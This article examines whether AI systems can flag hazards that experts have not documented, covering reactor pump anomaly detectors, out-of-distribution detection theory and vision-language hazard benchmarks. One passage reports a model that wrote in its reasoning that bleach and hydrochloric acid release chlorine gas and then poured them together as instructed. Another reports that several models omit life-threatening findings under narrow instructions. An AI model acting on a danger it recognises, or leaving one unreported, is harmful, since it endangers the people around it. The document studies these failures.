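# Can AI systems be trusted to flag unsafe conditions that human experts have not documented?

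## What counts as an unsafe condition that experts have not documented?

Engineers, doctors and regulators record the dangers they know about in documents such as hazard logs, operating manuals, technical standards and drug labels. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now look for dangers too, by monitoring sensors in power stations, reading medical scans, reviewing plant designs and searching patient records. Sometimes they flag a danger that the experts' records do not contain. Whether people should rely on these flags depends on how the systems work and on what counts as undocumented, since a danger missing from one company's log may be common knowledge at another plant.

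One small example is a monitor for two pumps in a simulated reactor, described in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The monitor tracked the reactor's power and, for each pump, the flow rate and the pressures at two seals. An anomaly detector trained on about four hours of normal running flagged data that departed too far from it. A classifier then identified the fault from a list of six. In 27 test runs, the monitor caught every fault, on average 7.4 seconds after it began, and identified each one correctly.

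Then the engineers simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, a fault that was not on the list. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation, apparently because it did not noticeably change any of the seven readings.

An operator using this monitor has to judge whether a flag is right and, when there is no flag, whether the monitor would have flagged something else that was wrong. The 27 correct answers are decent evidence that a flag is right, at least for faults like those six. But during the leak, they would have misled an operator who took them as evidence that no flag meant no fault.

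### Hazards and the records of them

An unsafe condition, or hazard, is a condition that can cause harm to people, property or the environment. SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes the US military's safety standard, which describes a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. Because a hazard can be potential, a flag can be correct even if no accident ever follows. Someone then has to investigate to determine whether the hazard is real, a step known as adjudication.

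The military standard also requires each programme to log its hazards, along with the mishaps they could cause and the measures against them. Many entries in such logs come from hazard analysis, a structured expert study of how a system could cause harm. An undocumented hazard is one missing from the records that the responsible experts rely on, even if someone else has already written it down.

### Four grades of novelty

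A claim that AI has discovered a hazard means little until it is clear how new the hazard was.

The least novel kind of undocumented condition is a new instance of a known fault. CBM Connect, an equipment-monitoring site, carries the operator's account of a pump at the Tufanbeyli power station in Turkey. The pump's vibration and current were normal while one bearing slowly heated to around 82°C. The plant's conventional alarms missed the rise, which a remote monitoring centre detected. Maintenance engineers know that bearings overheat, but nobody was watching this one. *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation* (Marshall, 2018) distinguishes abstract from concrete risk knowledge. In those terms, the plant had only abstract knowledge of the fault.

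Other hazards are missing from a site's own records but documented elsewhere. In 2005 a vapour cloud exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and some people argued at the time that such a violent explosion in the open was unprecedented. FABIG, an industry group that studies fires and explosions, lists earlier explosions at Newark (1983), Naples (1985), Saint Herblain (1991) and Sri Racha (1999), and concludes that a hazard assessment should have anticipated the accident.

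A hazard can also be undocumented even though it follows from mechanisms that people understand. In January 2008 a Boeing 777 lost thrust in both engines on its approach to Heathrow and came down some 330 metres short of the runway. *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, concludes that ice had probably built up inside the fuel system, broken loose and blocked the flow at a heat exchanger. Certification rules took no account of this "as the risk was unrecognised at that time". According to The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing*, researchers in the 1950s had already identified ice forming in fuel systems, but had not gone on to study what happens when accumulated ice breaks loose. It is easier to call such a hazard deducible after the accident than before it.

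The last category is undocumented hazards that nobody could have deduced. The Antarctic ozone hole may be an example. In 1984 a NASA team processed satellite data from the previous October, and its quality-control software (an ordinary filter, not AI) flagged an unusual number of very low ozone readings. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the team noticed the flags and investigated. This corrects the popular version, told in NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*, in which the software set such readings aside and people overlooked them. Scientists usually suspect a faulty sensor in such cases, and the only public real-time ozone data from Antarctica, taken at the South Pole, seemed to contradict the satellite. Bhartia (2018), a NASA scientist on that team, counts the discovery of the hole as a "Black Swan" event. Years after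 the discovery, scientists were still weighing rival explanations, including atmospheric circulation, the solar cycle and chlorine chemistry, which suggests that nobody could simply have deduced the hole beforehand. But the chlorine explanation turned out to be right, so someone applying a stricter standard might argue that the hole could have been deduced.

Risk researchers disagree about where to draw these lines. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, applies "black swan" to any extreme event that surprises people given what they know. This includes unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" that other people know about, and events that analysts considered but judged too improbable to happen. Buncefield looks like an unknown known. An event that analysts recorded and dismissed is a documented hazard. Haugen and Vinnem (2015),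 in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that the term should be restricted to unknown unknowns because the wider use misleads people and leads to poor risk management. The same concern applies to AI. If "unknown danger" covers both an overheating bearing and an ozone hole, an AI system's repeated success with bearings could be mistaken for evidence that it can detect hazards like the ozone hole.

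Success at one grade is weak evidence of success at another, because the grades call for different resources. Catching the bearing problem takes a temperature sensor and a record of normal temperatures. Anticipating Buncefield takes accident reports from other sites. Foreseeing the ice required someone to draw a further inference from a fact known in the 1950s, and with the ozone hole there was little to reason from except a measurement that looked wrong. Systems also don't simply progress from the easy grades to the hard ones. A crude filter flagged the ozone hole, but no filter on Buncefield's own readings could have revealed how violently a vapour cloud can explode in the open.

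Announcements that AI has found an unknown danger often concern a new instance of a known kind. In *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark (2023) ran a detector over ten months of data from a feedwater pump at a working nuclear plant. The detector had no list of faults to match against, and it gave a persistent warning of a bearing failure 2 days and 18 hours before staff noticed the problem on a routine round. The warning was useful, but when the researchers asked whether they had discovered any event that was not already documented, they answered "No", and every alert matched something in the plant's history.

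### Three kinds of system

Classifiers learn from labelled examples of each hazard. The pump classifier computes a score z for each of its six faults, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and reports the fault with the highest probability. The six probabilities always add up to one, so it reports one of the six faults for any input, even when the pump is running normally. Villarreal and colleagues therefore run a detector before the classifier.

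A classifier's training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of cases in the data it learned from, can at least be inspected. The pump engineers know that they generated 500 examples of each fault, at severities from 0.1 to 50 percent, and that every fault began instantly. A tube leak lies outside that distribution, and so does a seal that fails slowly. The engineers later trained a new classifier with the leak as a seventh label, and it performed worse than the original. But that classifier had labelled examples of the leak, so only the detector's failure is evidence about novel faults.

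Anomaly detectors learn only what normal looks like. The pump detector compresses a short window of readings, tries to rebuild the original values from the compressed form, and calculates the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where x is a reading and x̂ its reconstruction. Data unlike the training data should give a larger error. The engineers first set the alarm threshold at the largest error in normal running, but found that random variation could trigger it. They then doubled the threshold, which made small faults harder to detect.

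All the faults, including the six listed ones, were new to this detector, so its successes show that a system can flag a kind of fault it never trained on. However, the engineers had chosen its seven readings partly by watching how pump malfunctions showed up in trial runs.

"Outside the training distribution" here means unlike the sample of normal running. The detector only decides whether an input comes from outside, which is called out-of-distribution detection. It does not recognise danger, because an anomaly is any departure from what is normal or expected, harmful or not. Of the thirteen periods of alerts that Saxena and colleagues list for their feedwater pump, four followed manual adjustments of the oxygen level and three came from vibration sensors that had failed or lost power. The detector also cannot flag a hazard that leaves no trace in the inputs or that was already present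 in the "normal" data.

Language and vision models learn from general text and images, so they can describe a danger in words without a fault list or a baseline for the particular plant. *SayDo* (2026) tested current models in chat and in simulated robot control. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid releases chlorine gas, and then poured it as instructed. This danger is well documented, and the model identified it from general knowledge.

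Such knowledge does not guarantee that a model will flag the hazard. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models on images with latent hazards, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7% of cases. Written safety policies for each category of hazard considerably reduced most models' misses, but nobody has written a policy for an undocumented hazard. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Hazard Detection* that nobody can list hazards exhaustively, because they depend on context and change over time. They replace fixed hazard categories with written rules, and a vision-language model judges whether a scene complies with each rule, violates it or falls outside it. New rules are easy to add, but the method has the same limit, because the model cannot identify a danger as a violation if no rule mentions it.

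It is also hard to say what lies outside these models' training distribution. Developers often do not publish the training data, and a collection drawn from much of the public internet is too large to search for every paraphrase of a hazard. If a model had warned Buncefield's operators about an open-air explosion, it might have worked out the danger from the properties of petrol vapour or repeated an account of Naples. The operators would not need to care which for that one warning, but the difference matters for predicting later warnings and, above all, for judging what it means when the model gives none.

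### Counting flags and silences

Saxena and colleagues compared their detector's output with the condition of the feedwater pump hour by hour.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hours | 750 | 245 | 995 |
| Normal hours | 8 | 5,823 | 5,831 |
| Total | 758 | 6,068 | 6,826 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a system flags, here 750 of 995, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 8 of 5,831, or 0.14%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real, here 750 of 758, or 99%, and it helps an operator decide whether to believe a flag. It would be far lower at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate if faults were rare instead of filling one hour in seven. To decide whether to relax when there is no flag, the operator can use the "No flag" column, where 245 of 6,068 hours, about 4%, were faulty.

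These percentages depend on how the hours were labelled. When the researchers required an alert to persist for four hours, they dated the onset of the trouble later, which moved 114 hours from "faulty" to "normal". Sensitivity rose to 85%, although the same 750 hours were flagged. The labels also came from known issues, so if an unrecognised fault was present during the 5,823 quiet hours, the table counts the missed fault as a correct result.

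Three methods of testing whether a system can flag hazards all measure its sensitivity to hazards that somebody has identified at some point. The first scores the system against a list of hazards that experts have documented, so a correct flag that is missing from the list counts as a false alarm until somebody reviews it. The second plants hazards that the evaluators know about and the system does not. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) does this in simulated scenes and also checks whether models report hazards where nobody planted any. The third, a backtest, gives the system only information from before a past date and scores it on hazards that people recognised afterwards.

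### What the two sides dispute

One argument for relying on these systems is that they can monitor more data and draw on more sources than people can. Saxena and colleagues observe that a typical reactor subsystem yields several hundred measured or derived quantities, while the industry usually builds monitors for known failures of key components. They argue that a plant with few staff needs monitoring for all anomalies. A person cannot watch hundreds of channels every hour for ten months. Language models may also have been trained on accident reports that a depot's own engineers never read. Human experts miss hazards too, as the experts behind the 777's certification rules did with the ice.

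Sceptics answer that a system cannot be relied on for conditions that are missing from its data and unfamiliar to its evaluators. Villarreal and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the tube leak. They write that developers should understand the possible failure modes first, or they may collect the wrong data and lead operators to make needless repairs or miss necessary ones. This is a problem for supporters of general detectors, because people most want such a detector where they do not know the failure modes.

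The sceptics' point is stronger when the system raises no flag than when it raises one. A flag directs people to something they can examine, such as a bearing or a valve, and they can often check whether the problem is real without knowing how the system found it. The ozone team shows that they can also examine it and be misled. Without a flag, they have nothing in particular to examine, and ruling out every hazard would include those nobody has thought of. A human inspector who finds nothing leaves a similar gap, so much depends on whether the system and the inspector miss the same things. The engineers know of one gap in the pump monitor because they thought to simulate a tube leak. If they had simulated only the other six faults, their results would show 27 correct answers out of 27.

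## Can a detector recognise a kind of danger absent from its training data?

The anomaly detector on the simulated reactor pumps was trained only on data from normal operation. It flagged all six faults on the engineers' list but missed the tube leak. An operator would like to know in advance which new dangers a detector will catch and which it will miss. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection have studied this question mathematically and proved what can be guaranteed about a detector, and under which assumptions.

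### From normal records to an alarm

An engineer building such a detector starts with records of normal operation and chooses a score, a single number that should be high for records like these and low for anything else. The engineer fits the score to some of the normal records, computes it for others held out of training, and asks what rate of false alarms the operators can tolerate. If they accept 1% and there are 10,000 held-out records, the engineer sets the threshold just above the hundredth-lowest score. The detector then flags every record that scores below the threshold. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that an input x counts as normal if E(f(x)) ≥ λ, where f(x) is the network's output, E is a function that turns this output into one number, and λ is the threshold.

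This procedure uses no examples of danger, so the engineer can use it to measure the detector's false-alarm rate but not its sensitivity. The measured rate holds as long as normal operation does not change.

Detectors differ mainly in how they score records. Some measure how far a record lies from the normal ones, or how sparse the normal records are around it. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, takes the distance to the nearest class average and scales it by the normal spread, so a two-degree departure counts for more on a steady gauge than on one that fluctuates. Distance and density scores fail when a dangerous record lies close to normal records in the quantities the detector compares.

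The pump detector's score was its reconstruction error, which fails when the network rebuilds an abnormal record as accurately as a normal one.

Where a classifier is already running, engineers can use its confidence, usually its highest softmax probability, to detect unfamiliar inputs, which are expected to fit none of the classes well. This method fails when the network assigns a high probability to a wrong class, as often happens with inputs unlike anything in its training data. A variant called the energy score, T log Σ exp(z/T), is computed from the raw class scores z, with T as an adjustable constant. It keeps information about the overall size of the scores that softmax discards.

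*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen detectors on photographs. In one test, a network had learned to classify the images in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, and the detectors had to flag images from six other collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 99.6% of pictures of textures but only 17.7% of pictures from iSUN, a collection of scenes. Flagging images at random would have caught 5% of each. Testing this detector on textures alone would not have revealed how poorly it detects the iSUN scenes.

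Detection also depends on the underlying network. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training images flagged 67% of the foreign images on average when it used a network pretrained on a large general collection, and 30% when it used one trained on CIFAR-100 alone. Seleznova and colleagues had picked pairs of networks with similar accuracy on familiar images, so an engineer could not have predicted the difference from that accuracy. Confidence scores tended to do relatively better on the networks without pretraining, so no single score is a safe choice for every network.

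### A blind spot for every detector

These uneven results have a mathematical explanation, which Seleznova and colleagues give as a "no free lunch" theorem. Take any detector and let A be the set of records that it flags. Let P be the distribution of normal records and Q the distribution of records from some new danger. Then P(A) is the false-alarm rate and Q(A) is the sensitivity to that danger. If normal and new records turn up equally often, the detector's probability of error is

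error = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

Tossing a coin gives an error of ½, so the detector beats the coin only if Q(A) is larger than P(A), that is, if it flags the new danger more often than it flags normal running.

For any fixed detector that accepts some records, we can choose Q so that all the new cases fall among those records. The detector then misses every new case, so Q(A) = 0 and the error is ½ (1 + P(A)), or 50.5% for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that flags everything accepts no records, so this choice of Q is impossible, but P(A) and Q(A) both equal 1 and the error is ½.

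The new cases in this construction may look abnormal to a person. A detector accepts any record with a high enough score, which can include combinations of readings that never occurred in normal running. A different detector might flag them easily. Engineers can run the two detectors together to catch those cases, but the pair is itself a fixed detector with its own set of accepted records. The same new cases can get past every possible detector only if their readings follow exactly the same distribution as normal ones.

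Something close to the construction can happen unintentionally. ReAct, a method that clips unusually strong signals inside the network before computing confidence, did well in several of the photograph tests. But with the same settings on the CIFAR-100 network without pretraining, it flagged on average only 0.15% of the foreign images, while random flagging would have caught 5%.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal records, and a bolt in the machine's support starts to crack, but this doesn't affect any sensor reading. Records from the damaged machine look just like records from a healthy one, so the detector also flags 1% of them. The table compares the cracked bolt with a danger that changes a reading enough for the detector to flag 90% of cases. Each comparison uses 100,000 records, 100 of them from the damaged machine.

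| | Danger leaves the readings unchanged | Danger disturbs a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous records flagged | 1 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Normal records flagged | 999 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Flags that are real | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 90 of 1,089 (8.3%) |
| Unflagged records that are dangerous | 99 of 99,000 (0.1%) | 10 of 98,911 (0.01%) |

For the cracked bolt, the chance of danger is 0.1% before the detector runs and stays at 0.1% whether or not it flags the record, so the operator learns nothing from the result. A more sensitive threshold does not help, because a detector that flags 5% of normal records will also flag 5% of these dangerous ones. Waiting does not help either, because over 100 independent records the damaged machine and a healthy one each have a 63% chance of at least one flag. If engineers happened to inspect the damaged machine after a flag and found the crack, they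 might well credit the detector, even though it had flagged the machine by chance.

In the right-hand column, most flags are still false because the danger is rare. But a flag raises the estimated probability of danger by a factor of about 80, and the absence of a flag lowers it by a factor of about ten. Both columns have the same false-alarm rate, so an operator cannot use that rate to tell which column applies.

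### When detection can be learned

The no-free-lunch theorem is about a detector that someone has already built. A good enough algorithm, given more and more normal data, might still approach the performance of the best available detector, whatever the danger turned out to be. Fang and colleagues call detection "learnable" if such an algorithm exists. Formally, the expected gap between the learned detector's error and the lowest error in its family of detectors must be at most ε(n), where n is the number of normal training records and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must work for every pair of normal and new distributions under consideration.

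Ordinary classification, where the training data include labelled examples of every class, meets a standard like this for any distribution if the family of models has a finite VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility). By contrast, Fang and colleagues prove that if every pair of distributions is possible, out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging.

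When the same reading can come from either normal operation or a new danger, no detector can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers. The best trade-off depends on what the new dangers look like and how common they are, and training data from normal operation contain no information about either.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when normal and new records never overlap. This result applies to families of detectors that have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many different inputs. For detectors based on large enough neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

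Digital instruments satisfy that condition, but seven gauges that each distinguish 4,096 levels allow about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations of readings. The theorem guarantees success only as the number of training records grows without limit, and the pump detector had about four hours of records.

Two of their other results seem closer to practical situations. If there are only finitely many normal distributions, as when a developer has a handful of datasets, detection is learnable if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds. For each normal distribution, there must be a single detector that is almost as good as possible both on normal records and on every kind of new record that might appear alongside them. Detection is also learnable if some detector in a suitably limited family makes no errors and if normal and new records together cover the whole range of inputs, with a density that is nowhere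 too low or too high. New cases must then fill any gap in the normal data, and there is no obvious reason to expect an unknown danger to do so.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, generalise this work by relaxing the definition of learnability. "Uniform" learning requires a number of training records, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution under consideration. In "non-uniform" learning, the algorithm must still stop at some point, but the amount of data it needs may depend on the distribution. Several cases that cannot be learned uniformly can be learned non-uniformly.

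| Assumption about normal and new records | Can detection always be learned? |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | No |
| They lie more than a known distance τ apart | Yes, and uniformly if the normal records lie within a known range |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes, and uniformly if the normal records lie within a known range |
| They never coincide, and the normal records occupy a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, if there are two or more readings |
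| The same, and the normal records have a density, so that none of their probability sits exactly on the region's edge | Yes, but not uniformly |

The result in the top row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists in a family of finite VC dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses detectors that accept every value between 0 and 1 except one. An engineer cannot learn which value to exclude from normal records, however many they collect. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of distributions that never coincide, where α is the share of new cases. This bound is 25% when half the cases are new.

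In the second row, the algorithm simply accepts any record within τ of a training record and flags all others. By assumption, no dangerous record lies that close to a normal one, so the detector never accepts a dangerous record. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training records fill in the normal region. If the assumption holds, an operator can treat an unflagged record as safe. But this guarantee depends entirely on τ, which the engineer has to know beforehand.

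"Not learnable" means that no algorithm can be sure of approaching the best possible performance against every danger on the list. A detector can still be useful against some of them. For example, one that catches 90% of bearing failures at a false-alarm rate of 1% would be consistent with the theorems. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work universally and should design different ones for different situations.

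Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic, suggesting that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. That is plausible for benchmarks, where somebody chose the unfamiliar images. But nobody chose the undocumented hazards, and they may not be well separated from normal operation, so the argument is weaker support for relying on a detector to catch them. Even for images, Fang and colleagues describe the theory of "near" cases, where unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones, as an open question.

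### Assumptions that engineers can defend

To use these results, an engineer has to justify an assumption about unidentified dangers. A known range for the normal records is easy to justify, because every gauge has limits. A minimum distance τ between normal operation and the danger is much harder, since nobody can measure the distance to a danger that nobody has seen. The most promising assumption is that the danger must disturb something the sensors measure, because engineers can sometimes derive this assumption from physics without listing the dangers.

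When a pipe has a flow meter at each end, the two readings agree in normal operation, so pairs such as (10, 10) and (7, 7) lie on a straight line. A leak between the meters moves the pair off the line, for example to (10, 8). The cause could be corrosion, a bad weld, a loose fitting or something no engineer has ever recorded. The pair leaves the line in every case, because mass is conserved whatever caused the leak.

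Seleznova and colleagues prove a general version that applies to any continuous set of features that a network or an engineer computes from the input. The features of normal records span a space, which is the line in this example, and a record's score is the share of its squared length that lies within that space. The score is 1 for (10, 10) and 162/164, or about 0.988, for (10, 8). Any record with a score below 1 must come from outside the training distribution, whatever the new distribution is. Their detector, GradPCA, applies the idea to a network's gradients, which describe how its output would respond to small changes in its internal weights.

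The guarantee applies only to readings that are flagged, so the detector can still miss a danger. If the pipe wall gets thinner without leaking, the meters still agree, the score stays at 1 and the detector raises no flag. If the normal records span the whole space, as they would if the two flows varied independently, the detector cannot flag anything. Real meters disagree slightly even when nothing is wrong, so strictly speaking their normal readings do span the whole plane. Seleznova and colleagues prove a version that tolerates small errors in estimating the space, but it still assumes that the true normal data occupy only part of it. In practice the engineer has to allow a margin, which brings back false alarms and lets very small leaks go undetected.

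If the tube leak really left all seven readings almost unchanged, no score computed from those readings could have caught it reliably, and the remedy would be another sensor. An engineer who wants to claim that a detector covers unknown dangers can therefore list the physical effects a danger must produce for the detector to flag it, then ask colleagues to think of harm that produces none of them. The list gives people something to examine when the system raises no flag, though they may all overlook the same effect.

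The assumption also has to hold for the life of the equipment. A detector for a new plant may need retraining after a sensor ages or the operators change their routine, because what it learned as normal no longer matches how the plant runs.

### What the detectors do in autonomous systems

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones face the same problem in surroundings that nobody can fully describe beforehand. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) survey detection methods from the standpoint of safety engineers, who have to argue in a documented "safety case" that a system is acceptably safe. This argument covers only a stated set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain, and detectors help establish when a vehicle has left it.

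Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate three possible gaps. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. The training images may include too few examples of a rare European sign, even though it is inside the domain. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. Any of these gaps can cause the car to misread a sign, but each would need a different fix.

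The survey concludes that detection will be vital to safe autonomous systems but only one part of their monitoring. Other monitors should check the sensors, the surroundings, the flow of data and the model's outputs and delays. When the detector flags something, the system might call a human operator or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance, and engineers might later retrain the model and revise the safety case. Developers can also use detectors before deployment to find gaps in the training data. Hodge and colleagues want numerical requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated sensitivity, because developers cannot test a detector against a requirement as vague as "a robust OOD detector".

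Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, and a detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious accidents. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate would mean 360 errors an hour. They argue that missed cases should usually count for more than a good average score, although too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

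The survey also describes a "feature gap", which is another form of the cracked bolt problem. A new object can differ greatly in meaning from familiar ones but share the textures and shapes that an algorithm compares, so it looks normal in the data. Conversely, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings may become highly uncertain under a black ceiling, even though the ceiling's colour makes no difference to the task. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle novelty tends to make it less robust to noise and other minor changes, and the survey treats this trade-off as unsolved.

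Hodge and colleagues report only limited work on verifying these detectors in safety-critical domains. Few of the papers they reviewed give running times, and even fewer consider the worst-case time, which matters for a vehicle that has a fraction of a second to react. Field evidence about new faults is slow to collect because a fault has to occur while the detector is running. The feedwater-pump detector, for example, flagged no new fault in ten months.

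According to the survey, foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text and images, show some promise because one such model could support detectors for many tasks. But Hodge and colleagues warn that the training data may already contain the supposedly unfamiliar cases, which could inflate the model's score on a novelty test.

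## Do vision and language models report dangers they were not asked about?

An anomaly detector can flag a strange reading, but a person then has to work out whether it means danger. General-purpose models might do both. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so an engineer can give it a written definition of danger and ask whether a scene fits, without first collecting and labeling photographs of the danger. In principle, the model could then flag a hazard that nobody has listed.

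For that to work, the model has to apply the definition correctly and mention the hazard even when the user has asked about something else. Recent models recognise most visible hazards when asked to look for them, but they also raise many false alarms. When given a narrower task, several of them leave out life-threatening findings that they readily report under a broader instruction.

### Danger defined in words

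Ng and colleagues replaced fixed hazard categories with written rules and measured how well models apply them. They took 54 rules from workplace regulations and road law, grouped them into fifteen sets such as ladder use and vehicle loads, and collected 3,006 stock photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses. The model judges each photograph against the five rule sets for its setting, answering "complied", "violated" or "not applicable" for each set.

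Four small open models tried this without any training on the task. The best, LLaVA-CoT, gave the right answer 68% of the time. However, a program that always answered "not applicable" would be right about 60% of the time, because most of the 15,030 pairings match a photograph with a rule that does not apply to it, such as a photograph of a ladder with a rule about cranes. Macro-F1 is a better measure here because it averages a score for each of the three answers, combining precision and recall, so a program cannot do well by giving only the most common answer. LLaVA-CoT's macro-F1 was 0.64, compared with about 0.25 for always answering "not applicable". The model was therefore applying the rules, but not reliably enough to depend on.

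The wording of the prompt made a large difference. One model, LLaVA, was right 31% of the time when it was simply asked to classify the image, and 67% of the time with a longer prompt that included instructions to check whether the rule applied and to think before answering.

Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on about 4,000 labelled pairs for each setting, which raised its accuracy to between 83% and 91%. But they trained and tested it on the same fifteen rule sets, so these scores do not show whether it could apply a rule set it had not seen. The scores without fine-tuning are more relevant to a newly written rule. They may understate what today's much larger models can do, but they may also overstate how well the tested models would handle real regulations, which contain many exceptions. The researchers removed clauses containing "except" or "unless" to keep the rules unambiguous.

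*GAFT* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on a type of hazard left out of its training. The researchers drove a wheeled rover through a forest and recorded the camera images from just before it got stuck. The rover got stuck on either long, pale fallen logs or short, dark stumps. The researchers trained a hazard classifier on one kind of obstacle and tested it on the other, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. With DINOv2 unmodified, the classifier flagged only 5% of the images showing the unfamiliar obstacle. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the labelled hazards lowered this to between 0.3% and 3.5%, probably because DINOv2 had learned what one kind of obstacle looked like.

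Xu and colleagues had more success when they gave the model a physical hint about danger. DINOv2 does not process language, so they had to supply the hint as geometry. Using 15,223 images with depth measurements from another robot, none of them labelled for hazards, they trained the model to attend to nearby objects between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground. The classifier then flagged 36% of the images of the unfamiliar obstacle, and 75% of its flags were right. It still missed most of the images, but the rover took about three on each approach, so it had more than one chance to detect the obstacle. The result suggests that broad visual training alone does not teach a model what will trap a rover, and that a description of how the harm happens can help it detect obstacles it has not seen.

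### Hazards outside the label list

Autonomous driving researchers have set up a public contest around a similar problem. Driving datasets usually have a fixed list of labels, such as car and pedestrian, which may not include a wild boar in the road. For *COOOL* ("Challenge of Out-of-Label"), AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards, including kangaroos, smoke and plastic bags as well as ordinary traffic. They released the videos without the answers, so contestants had no labelled examples from the set to train on.

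Each program had to identify when the driver started to react, pick out the hazardous objects, and name them. The organisers averaged the accuracies on the three tasks. To discourage guessing, they divided the number of objects a program chose correctly by the number of real hazards or the number of objects it chose, whichever was larger.

Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system that finished second of 32 teams. It reduced error by 33% compared with the baseline program, which chose the object closest to the centre of the picture. (A reduction of that size would raise a score of 40% to about 60%.) The system inferred the driver's reaction from sudden changes in the motion of the picture. To find hazards, it combined closeness to the centre with an ordinary image classifier and a list of things that belong in traffic, such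 as cars and trucks. It treated anything off the list as a hazard. A vision-language model called Molmo then described the object.

The contest was easier than driving. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the candidate objects, so the programs did not have to find hazards such as a distant boar themselves. At the moment the driver reacted, there were most often three boxes to choose from. Every video contained a hazard, so the programs could not raise a false alarm on an uneventful drive. In the naming task, the organisers checked only whether the right word appeared in the description, and one of Picek and colleagues' prompts asked for five likely labels at once.

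The contest's hazards were missing from standard training labels, but they were documented in the sense used here. Australian drivers know about kangaroos, and the driver in each video had reacted to the hazard. The contest is therefore evidence about dangers that are recorded elsewhere but missing from the car's own list.

*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the second round, added videos in which nothing goes wrong, which made false alarms possible, and the set grew to about 700 videos. A program must now classify each video as showing a hazard, an accident or neither. It also estimates how soon the event will happen, identifies its type and who is involved, and rates the severity of any crash. A vision-language model turns these answers into a short written report, and human judges compare the best entries for accuracy and clarity.

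*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, tests models with structured questions about the scene and the event in dashcam videos of incidents and near-incidents. The questions make answers easier to score, but they also direct the model's attention to what matters, and a model in a car on the road would not have that help.

### Dangerous or merely odd

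By using a list of ordinary traffic, Picek and colleagues treated anything unusual as dangerous. That was a sensible shortcut in a contest where every video contained a hazard, but most unusual things on a road or building site are harmless. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can distinguish dangerous things from merely unusual ones.

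They labelled 610 images in four classes: 213 safe, 113 anomalous but not hazardous, 111 hazardous but not anomalous, and 173 both. A scene was hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm to people or put property in serious danger. It was anomalous if something visible clearly broke the normal expectations for that place. Unlike Ng and colleagues' rules about ladders and cranes, this definition of a hazard isn't limited to particular objects, so it could in principle cover a danger that nobody has written a rule about.

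Every prompt told the model that it was inspecting the scene to help first responders, gave both definitions and asked for two yes-or-no labels. One version added only short instructions to look for sources of harm and for irregularities. Another gave four worked examples, one from each class. The last asked the model to consider the hazards first, then the anomalies, and then give the final labels.

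The table lists the results for hazards as precision (positive predictive value) followed by recall (sensitivity).

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.98 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.99 |
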